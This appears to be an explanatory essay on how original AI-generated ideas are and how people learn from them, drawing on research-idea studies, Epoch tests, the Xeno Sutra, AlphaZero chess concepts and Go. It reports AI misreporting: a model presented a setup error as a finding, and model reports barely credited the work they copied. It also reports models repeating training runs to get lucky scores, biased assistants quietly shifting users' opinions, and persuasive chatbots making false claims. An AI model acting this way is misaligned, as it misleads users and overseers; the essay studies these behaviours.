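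The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Descartes combined algebra with geometry, both ancient, and the result was still a new idea. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were likewise in the literature before Alpöge and Claude used them. But nobody seems to have proposed replacing multiplicity with about √*x* lifts in a row, which is the sort of unexpected connection Tao had described.

Yates wonders whether the proof is mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but Go players later studied and admired it. It was a single stone that everyone could see at once. The chain of √*x* lifts is the nearest equivalent in the Riemann proof because it can be stated in one sentence, though specialists need hundreds of pages to see that it works.

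That suggestion may have been an overlooked idea, since few people would have thought of Stepanov's method and long chains of theta lifts together. The whole proof is a better example of an idea that took too much work for people to find. It required a specialist's plan, a working knowledge of many fields and an enormous amount of detailed checking, and no person had combined these in more than 160 years.

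None of the cases gives much reason to think that people have met an idea that no one can grasp. Sernau's rewriting showed that more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary, so most of the archive's length did not come from deep ideas. Mathematicians have had the remaining argument for only a few weeks, so they do not yet know whether one person can hold it in mind.

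## How new are AI's ideas where nothing can check them?

Once Lean had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody needed to argue about whether the proof was new, because mathematicians had wanted one since 1859 and would have heard of an earlier one. Most ideas are harder to judge. If a model suggests why a war began or how a library should arrange its books, no program can confirm that the suggestion is good, and someone may already have made it in a book few people remember.

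New ideas are easy to produce if they don't have to be good. "Tax rivers by the number of vowels in their names" is probably a new policy proposal, because nobody has had a reason to make it. An original idea has to be worth having as well as new, and it can take decades to find out whether it is. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until studies of the sea floor supported it in the 1960s. Without such evidence, people have to judge an idea by how it looks, and a random idea can look much like an original one. That may be why, when Artiles and colleagues tested their search for overlooked ideas, human raters gave fairly good marks even to random combinations of research methods.

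### A blind comparison of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI-generated ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal for a better way to prompt language models, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another program then put all the proposals into the same style. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from AI. Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

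The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. When one of the experimenters chose the best AI proposals by hand, the average rose to 5.81. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them into two halves and checked whether both halves rated the same ideas best and worst. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference agreed 71.9% of the time. Averaging a hundred reviews can still reveal a real difference, but a single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence that an idea is new.

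A reviewer can show that an idea isn't new by finding an earlier example, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers for this purpose. Showing that no earlier example exists is much harder. The reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, enough time to notice a familiar method but not to search a whole field.

The contest also favoured the AI system in one respect, because it compared the system's selected ideas with fairly typical ideas from experts. The system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and submitted those it ranked highest. Most of the experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before.

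The most original people may do better than AI. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a rope and a pencil. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat theirs. Those chatbots are long out of date, and people who are good at finding uses for a rope may not be good at finding research ideas.

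### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A research proposal can at least be tested by doing the research, though this is slow and expensive. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea from the earlier study. Of these researchers, 24 got an idea from the AI system and 19 got one from a person. They could change details such as which data to use, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

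| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

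Some fall in effectiveness is to be expected, because a promising method can turn out not to work. The fall in novelty is odder, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone had already thought of the idea. If the second group of reviewers was right, the first group had overrated novelty by about a point. The second group had more information and spent 53 minutes on each review instead of 32. They may have recognized existing methods that had been described in unfamiliar terms. But reading disappointing results may also have led them to rate everything lower. In either case, experts' ratings of novelty depended on something besides how new the ideas were.

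### Newer models on open-ended work

Models have improved enormously since 2024, but more at some tasks than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also suggest such a gap. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

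The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to choose the best from its own and people's ideas may not help much.

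Progress has been quick even where nothing can check AI's ideas. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. In the November test, Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. These scores don't measure originality directly, since much of Epoch's work requires clear charts and careful analysis more than new ideas.

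An example from the October test shows how an error can look like a discovery. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on some other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The finding was new only because it came from a setup mistake that nobody else had made.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test whose score could show whether an idea worked but not whether it was new. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better post-training technique and gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics chips. For comparison, it used a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

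Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous assessment. This fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a lucky score.

The models' reports described their techniques in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work. Owen and Bye could tell that the methods drew on that work because they could see the models' reasoning. A reader with only the reports would have needed to know the literature well to recognize this. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match its results, so the difficulty wasn't only in having the idea.

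This was a single task, and a hard one, because most human attempts to invent a technique don't produce one that good either. Narayanan, one of the researchers who see a gap between verifiable and open-ended work, says separately that AI agents still show limits in creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but gives these limits little weight because newer models might soon overcome them.

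Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, already finds both qualities in Fable 5.2. Mollick asked it to make the most impressive thing it could for a newsletter's readers, and in one attempt it produced a video with a twist ending that Mollick considers about as good as a human expert's. This is some evidence that models can do something original without a verifier, but it is one person's impression of one video, and Mollick did not search for similar videos that people had already made.

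The gap may exist because developers mostly have to rely on people's ratings where no verifier can reward correct answers. If even experts mistake unfamiliar wording for a new idea, training on their ratings could teach a model to write proposals that sound original whether or not they are.

Replacing the experts with models doesn't yet solve this problem. In the 2024 study, the best model judge agreed with the experts' ranking only 53.3% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later evidence that models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical correctness and too little to novelty. The difficulty of judging ideas also affects how we measure the gap, because a model might already have produced a good idea that its human judges failed to recognise.

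### The Xeno Sutra

Researchers can test a proposed experiment by running it, but nobody can test a religious poem that way, so its readers have even less evidence to judge it by. Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025) argue in *The Xeno Sutra* that people can still find meaning and value in one written by a language model. A sutra is a Buddhist text said to contain the Buddha's teaching, and the researchers don't claim that this poem is a real one.

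In April 2025 Shanahan, who studies AI, had a 29-turn conversation with ChatGPT o3. It began with the theory that the universe is conscious, and moved on to whether a good enough imitation of consciousness could become real consciousness. Shanahan then invited the model to play a conscious AI that meets Maitreya, the future Buddha, and to recite Maitreya's message for humanity. In the prompt, Shanahan asked for something so strange and beautiful that "no human alive today can grasp its full meaning". The model produced four versions, and the researchers kept the one that had the most striking imagery and seemed deepest.

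The third of its twelve verses describes emptiness as speaking in four notes, *ka la ré Ōm*, and adds that "Each note contains the others curled tighter than Planck." Emptiness is the Buddhist doctrine that nothing exists independently of other things. The Planck scale is the smallest scale of length and time that current physics can make sense of. Shanahan and colleagues reason that if the notes are curled more tightly than that, nobody could separate them in space or time. Each note would exist only through its relation to the others, as the doctrine holds for everything.

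The ninth verse describes a library, and the tenth tells the reader to "Choose none, read all". When the covers close, "an author walks away who has never existed before". The researchers interpret this as a description of how a language model learns, since it doesn't choose what it reads during training and becomes a new writer by the end.

Both readings fit the words well, but neither reveals an unfamiliar idea. The Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna argued for emptiness about 1,800 years ago, and writers have compared Eastern religion with modern physics since at least the 1970s. On this reading, the tenth verse describes a process that AI developers had already explained in plain language. Shanahan and colleagues call the poem's philosophical ideas commonplace in Buddhist literature but consider its treatment of them unconventional.

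The commentary contains a more interesting idea. In Buddhist thought, a person who awakens sees through the illusion of a separate self. The researchers suggest that an AI would not have to do this, because it never had a human-like self. It would only need reminding that it had always been a product of training on an enormous amount of text, with no centre. The verses don't state this. Someone who already knew how language models work and what Nāgārjuna taught could find the idea in them, but could also have thought of it without the poem.

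At least some of the poem's wording is probably new. The researchers searched the web for 27 unusual phrases from it and found no match for 21, including "strata of velvet integers". But new phrases are as easy to produce as new tax proposals, and they don't have to express an idea. For example, "the teaspoon that forgives the rain" is probably new too, but it expresses no idea.

### Who supplied the depth?

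Shanahan's prompts asked for a sutra, written obscurely, about a meeting with Maitreya outside time. The subject of conscious AI came from the earlier conversation. The doctrines came from the training text, as did many of the images, such as mirrors, echoes and dances, which the researchers say often turn up when people discuss spiritual matters with language models.

Choosing among the versions added less detail. By the measure Timothy Gowers suggested for mathematical hints, picking one version out of four takes two yes-or-no choices, and picking one out of 400 would take fewer than nine. But the researchers chose the version that seemed deepest, so they had selected for the depth they then reported in their commentary.

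The interpreters added a good deal of their own. They link the syllable *ka* to a Sanskrit root meaning "to create", and point out that "lattice" in the fifth verse sounds like "lotus". Any English text containing the word "lattice" would allow the same comparison. These links show how much the interpreters knew but give little information about the poem.

Shanahan and colleagues might not object to this. Because anyone with a chatbot can now produce endless texts of this kind, they recommend choosing a few and studying them closely, as religious scholars do with scripture. In their view, a text gains meaning and value from the depth of the commentary people write about it. This may be a sensible way to decide what to read, but it makes a text's value poor evidence that the model produced a new idea, because a learned enough commentator could write deep commentary on almost any text.

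Experiments in psychology suggest another explanation. Readers who expect a sentence to have a deep meaning can supply one themselves, and may then credit the sentence with it. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a computer had assembled at random from impressive-sounding words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." The sentences were grammatical but nobody had meant anything by them, yet people rated them somewhat profound on average. More reflective participants tended to give lower ratings.

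The Xeno Sutra is well suited to this effect. Its prompt asked for a text beyond human understanding, so vagueness looks like success. The model had also learned from plenty of human writing that presents itself as too deep for ordinary readers, so it could imitate that style.

The researchers expect some readers to call the text "word salad", and reply that its dense symbols and allusions reward close reading. Their best evidence is how the verses fit together. The third verse introduces the four syllables, and the fourth gives each one a meaning: a fracture, a mirror, lightning and a hush. The fifth builds up the sequence one syllable at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence. A generator that picked words at random would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and a four-word sentence is too short to contain it.

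This is a good reply to the claim that the poem is random. The model wrote something with a consistent structure, and the researchers didn't invent all of it. But a poem can be coherent and rich in allusions and still contain only old ideas. Shanahan and colleagues claim only that people can find meaning in what the model produced. They don't say where that meaning comes from, and allow that it might come from the user, the people who wrote the training text or the readers.

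An experiment could measure how much of the poem's meaning comes from its readers. Several scholars would separately write down what each of three poems teaches: the chosen poem, one of the rejected versions, and a mixture of lines from all four. They would not know which was which. If they agreed about the chosen poem but not about the mixture, the chosen poem would be guiding them towards a particular meaning. To show that it carried a new idea, they would also have to agree on something that none of them could find in earlier writing.

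Even that would not show that the poem contained something nobody can grasp. If scholars can explain a line, people can grasp it, and if they can't, they have no way to tell it from a line that means nothing. Readers who couldn't follow the hard pages of a physics textbook would still have evidence that those pages meant something, because people have built machines from them, but there is no such evidence for the obscure lines of the Xeno Sutra.

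## Can people learn ideas that a machine found first?

Games are a good place to find out whether people can learn ideas that a machine had first. The best programs play chess and Go far better than any person. Someone who learns an idea from a chess program can also play more games and see whether they win more often, whereas readers of an obscure poem can't easily test what they think it taught them.

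### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, gives the player strength towards the centre but lets the opponent take ground along the edge. Professionals often made this trade against a stone on the third line, but against one on the fourth, the opponent gets an extra row of ground, which players generally considered too much to give away.

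Commentators first took AlphaGo's move for a mistake, partly because they could count the territory it was giving up, while the strength it gained would matter only in fights that hadn't started yet. Their rule of thumb also came from games between people, who had rarely tried the alternative. AlphaGo was trained on human games before it played against itself, so it could estimate how likely a person was to make the same move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimate was 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

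In 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote Ke's reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

Any professional Go player could have played AlphaGo's move 37, so it looks like an idea people had overlooked. Copying the move is easy, but learning the idea behind it requires knowing when a shoulder hit on the fifth line is worth the territory it gives up, and one famous example isn't enough to learn that from.

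### Getting concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, taught itself chess from the rules alone. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its neural network encodes many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

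AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, and a search procedure explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, *v*, that gives a high total when the concept is present. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with continuations it rated clearly worse. They looked for weights such that, at each step,

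*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is the list for a worse one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. For example, if the lists are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 4), the weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, to leave out irrelevant information. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

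To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it should score about 61% of the points against the weaker one.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, learned the concept more slowly. The researchers eliminated 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

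The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of numbers from each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones, regardless of how many patterns were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Passing this filter is some evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of people's, but it can't rule out that a player had already thought of it.

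### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. They first tried to find the best move in about four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play, but were given no explanation and weren't told which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

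| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, but its counts give about 9 percentage points. Together, the four went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

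One puzzle shows what they were trying to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but it drew out a pawn move that weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White has the better game after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn had stayed on its original square.

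Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but combining them here for a long-term advantage was unfamiliar. One grandmaster called it "not natural". That grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on the concept this puzzle came from. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Players may have learned to recognise something that neither they nor the researchers can put into words.

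Four people are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would do. The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved for other reasons. The later puzzles might have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect surprising moves, although Schut and colleagues think players this good look for those anyway. A better test would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles and see whether they improved as much. The researchers did make this sort of comparison with the student programs.

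Because of the filtering, the results also don't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had learned. Some discarded concepts may have been useful ideas that are hard to teach, but many were probably not useful.

### What professional Go players learned

Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals soon began training with them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

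A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points by which its chance of winning falls short of that of the best move found by the Go program KataGo. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97. Players' average score barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. After 2016 these novel moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before the programs arrived, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, narrowing the gap to 0.09 points.

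The researchers tested whether players had improved by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence never played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dating them just before the programs became available. Moves copied from such games would then no longer have counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

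These tests make it unlikely that players are only memorising, but they may still be memorising a good deal. A player can memorise a program's second choice, or its reply to a common mistake. Players also memorise sequences for a single corner, which they can use even when the rest of the board is new.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied these corner sequences in professional games. The most popular sequence after 2017 had almost never appeared before then, but soon made up 18.7% of those played. Players spent less time on these sequences and more on the later, less predictable parts of the game, which suggests that they had prepared the openings in advance.

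The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment in which professional players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. Military life could have held them back in other ways, but the result fits the view that people were learning from the programs. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

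The programs changed players' first two moves much less. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed these moves in 118,348 games played since 1600. The popularity of different opening moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. Young professionals in Japan had changed these moves far more in the 1930s, without computers. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding because they looked at eight-move sequences, in which players may begin in the usual places and then continue differently.

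People have also learned only part of what the programs can do. Beheim notes that no person has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the ratings are taken literally, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of the difference probably comes from the program's calculation rather than its ideas, and better teaching might not remove that part.

It is also unclear how well professionals understand the moves they have adopted. *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* reports that they now train to copy the programs' moves "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them". Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says the top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. That figure isn't strong evidence of copying, because professionals' moves matched KataGo's about 40% of the time in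 Shin and colleagues' sample, which begins in 1950.

### Passing an idea from person to person

For a machine's idea to become part of human knowledge, the people who learn it have to pass it on. A 2022 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. In it, 177 people chose paths through small networks. Each step added or subtracted points, and the best path often began with a large loss. People tend to avoid such paths even when they can see the later rewards.

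The researchers arranged players in chains of eight. Each player watched the previous player's solution to a network and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had tuned it to score about as well as a person but to accept large losses much more readily.

On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. The next player gained about 13, which could have been luck, and later players showed no sign of a benefit. Players didn't know which solutions came from the algorithm, yet they copied about 17% fewer of its moves than of a person's equally good solution. They were also less willing to copy people who had accepted large losses, so they were probably put off by the moves themselves rather than by distrust of machines.

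A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people for a similar puzzle with ten moves. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could then collect 400 points seven times, for a total of 2,650.

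The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three players in the first generation were programs trained on 1,000 networks. In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In the groups with programs, people in the next generation always learned it, and in 9 of the 15, people still used it in the last generation.

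The players had to apply the strategy to new networks, so they weren't just repeating particular paths. In each later generation of the groups with programs, about 30% to 50% of people also described the strategy in writing. Nobody in the next generation saw these descriptions. Others may have used the strategy without being able to state it.

Several differences could explain why the strategy lasted this time. Players could see the average scores of five people or programs from the previous generation and choose whom to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer. They then watched the solutions of the one they chose, repeated them, tried the networks themselves and got feedback. The same strategy also worked on nearly every network. These all changed at once, so comparing the two experiments can't show which mattered most.

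### What makes a machine's idea learnable

The strategy in the later experiment can be stated in one sentence: accept small losses early to reach the big rewards. In pilot studies, people couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, but they found the simplest strategies without help. The researchers chose a puzzle between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that some machine ideas are hard for people to find but easy to learn, but it doesn't show how common such ideas are, because the puzzle was selected this way.

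AlphaZero's concepts have no one-sentence summary, and the grandmasters learned them from examples instead. Learning from examples probably works better for people who already know a lot. In Go, the strongest professionals adopted the new corner sequences more than the weakest did. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so players need great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up.

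Quick feedback helps too. A Go player can try a different move and within seconds see the program's new estimate of the chance of winning. The grandmasters couldn't do this, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players test their own moves against AlphaZero in future studies.

Existing habits can make even a simple idea hard to adopt. Accepting an early loss is easy to understand, but people in the 2022 chains still drifted back to avoiding losses. Shoulder hits on the fifth line and queen sacrifices also go against what players normally learn. Such habits are easier to overcome when the benefit is large and visible, as it was in the later experiment.

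A machine can be useful without teaching people new ideas. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions, but its methods have so far not given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### From games to text

Unlike a list of moves, a text can state an idea directly and compare it with familiar ones, and a chatbot can answer questions about it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their actions in English, which may speed up human learning. Explanations might especially help people who lack a grandmaster's ability to learn from examples alone.

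But a clear explanation can still be wrong about why a move works. Schut and colleagues avoided this risk by showing only AlphaZero's moves. In all these studies, researchers could measure the quality of the play that learners copied, so the results apply better to learning from text that readers can check.

Mathematics and programming are the closest cases to Go. The people who shortened Alpöge and Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis could use Lean to check that each new version still worked, much as a Go player can consult KataGo. A mathematician who learns a technique from a model can also try it on another problem. This takes longer than a game of Go, but failure is usually easy to recognise.

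Other subjects give much weaker feedback. A manager who adopts a model's theory about why staff leave may wait years to see any effect, and the economy may change in the meantime. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated something similar by making scores less reliable, good strategies failed to spread or last. People who read an explanation of why a war began get no score at all, so they might forget a correct explanation and pass on a worse one that fits better with what they already believe.

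## How do ideas pass from machine text into people's beliefs and speech?

The Go professionals who studied AI's moves were trying to learn from them. Most people who read machine text just want to finish an email or get an answer, but they may pick up other things without meaning to.

Machine text can give people a word, a conclusion or an idea they can use. Suppose a chatbot explains to a gardener why her tomatoes have black patches underneath. She may remember only the name, blossom-end rot, or may come away believing that tomatoes need regular watering. If she follows the explanation, she will understand that the patches form when too little calcium reaches the fruit, and that calcium travels in water. She can then work out that peppers might have the same problem, even if the chatbot never mentioned them.

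Researchers have mostly studied words and conclusions, which they can measure by counting words or asking people what they believe.

### Suggestions while writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers gave half of this group an assistant set to argue that social media is good for society, and the other half one set to argue that it is bad.

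People using an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of the influence, since people could accept a suggestion by pressing a key, and those who finished quickly were influenced most. But people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

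In a survey soon after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The researchers didn't follow up, so the effect may have faded within a day.

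Few people noticed that the assistant was biased. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

New arguments probably don't explain the whole effect. If these arguments had gradually convinced people, their later sentences should have leaned further towards the assistant's view than their earlier ones, but the influence was about as strong from the start. Jakesch and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions interrupted people's own trains of thought. People may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written.

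A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 participants and covered more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called it reasonable and balanced. Similar arguments shown as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so seeing the suggestions while working out what to say seems to matter.

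A model's slant can also reach readers when the writer doesn't share it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers sounded more opinionated when they had used it. In a further test, the more the AI distorted a writer's views, the more its text persuaded readers.

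### Arguments in conversation

Writing assistants influence people without openly trying to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested chatbots whose only task was to persuade. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

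A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points.

The researchers also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
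| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to what the AI knows about each person, which many people fear, had the smallest effect here. Filling the conversation with information worked much better. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and instructing the AI to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

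Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions overall, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, were false. An average conversation contained about one false claim.

The models' persuasiveness didn't seem to come from false claims. Telling one model to make up information led it to produce more of them but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The false claims didn't noticeably reduce persuasion either, so people probably weren't telling them apart from true ones. It is encouraging that people respond to evidence, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, so they were responding partly to the reasons and partly to the impression that the chatbot had many of them.

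Few people can produce facts as quickly as AI can, which may be why *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. But participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss an issue for money, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

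### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a longer-lasting effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated.

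In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by about 21%, compared with 1% in the control group. More than a quarter of those who had discussed their theory no longer thought it was probably true. Two months later, the researchers found no significant return to the old belief.

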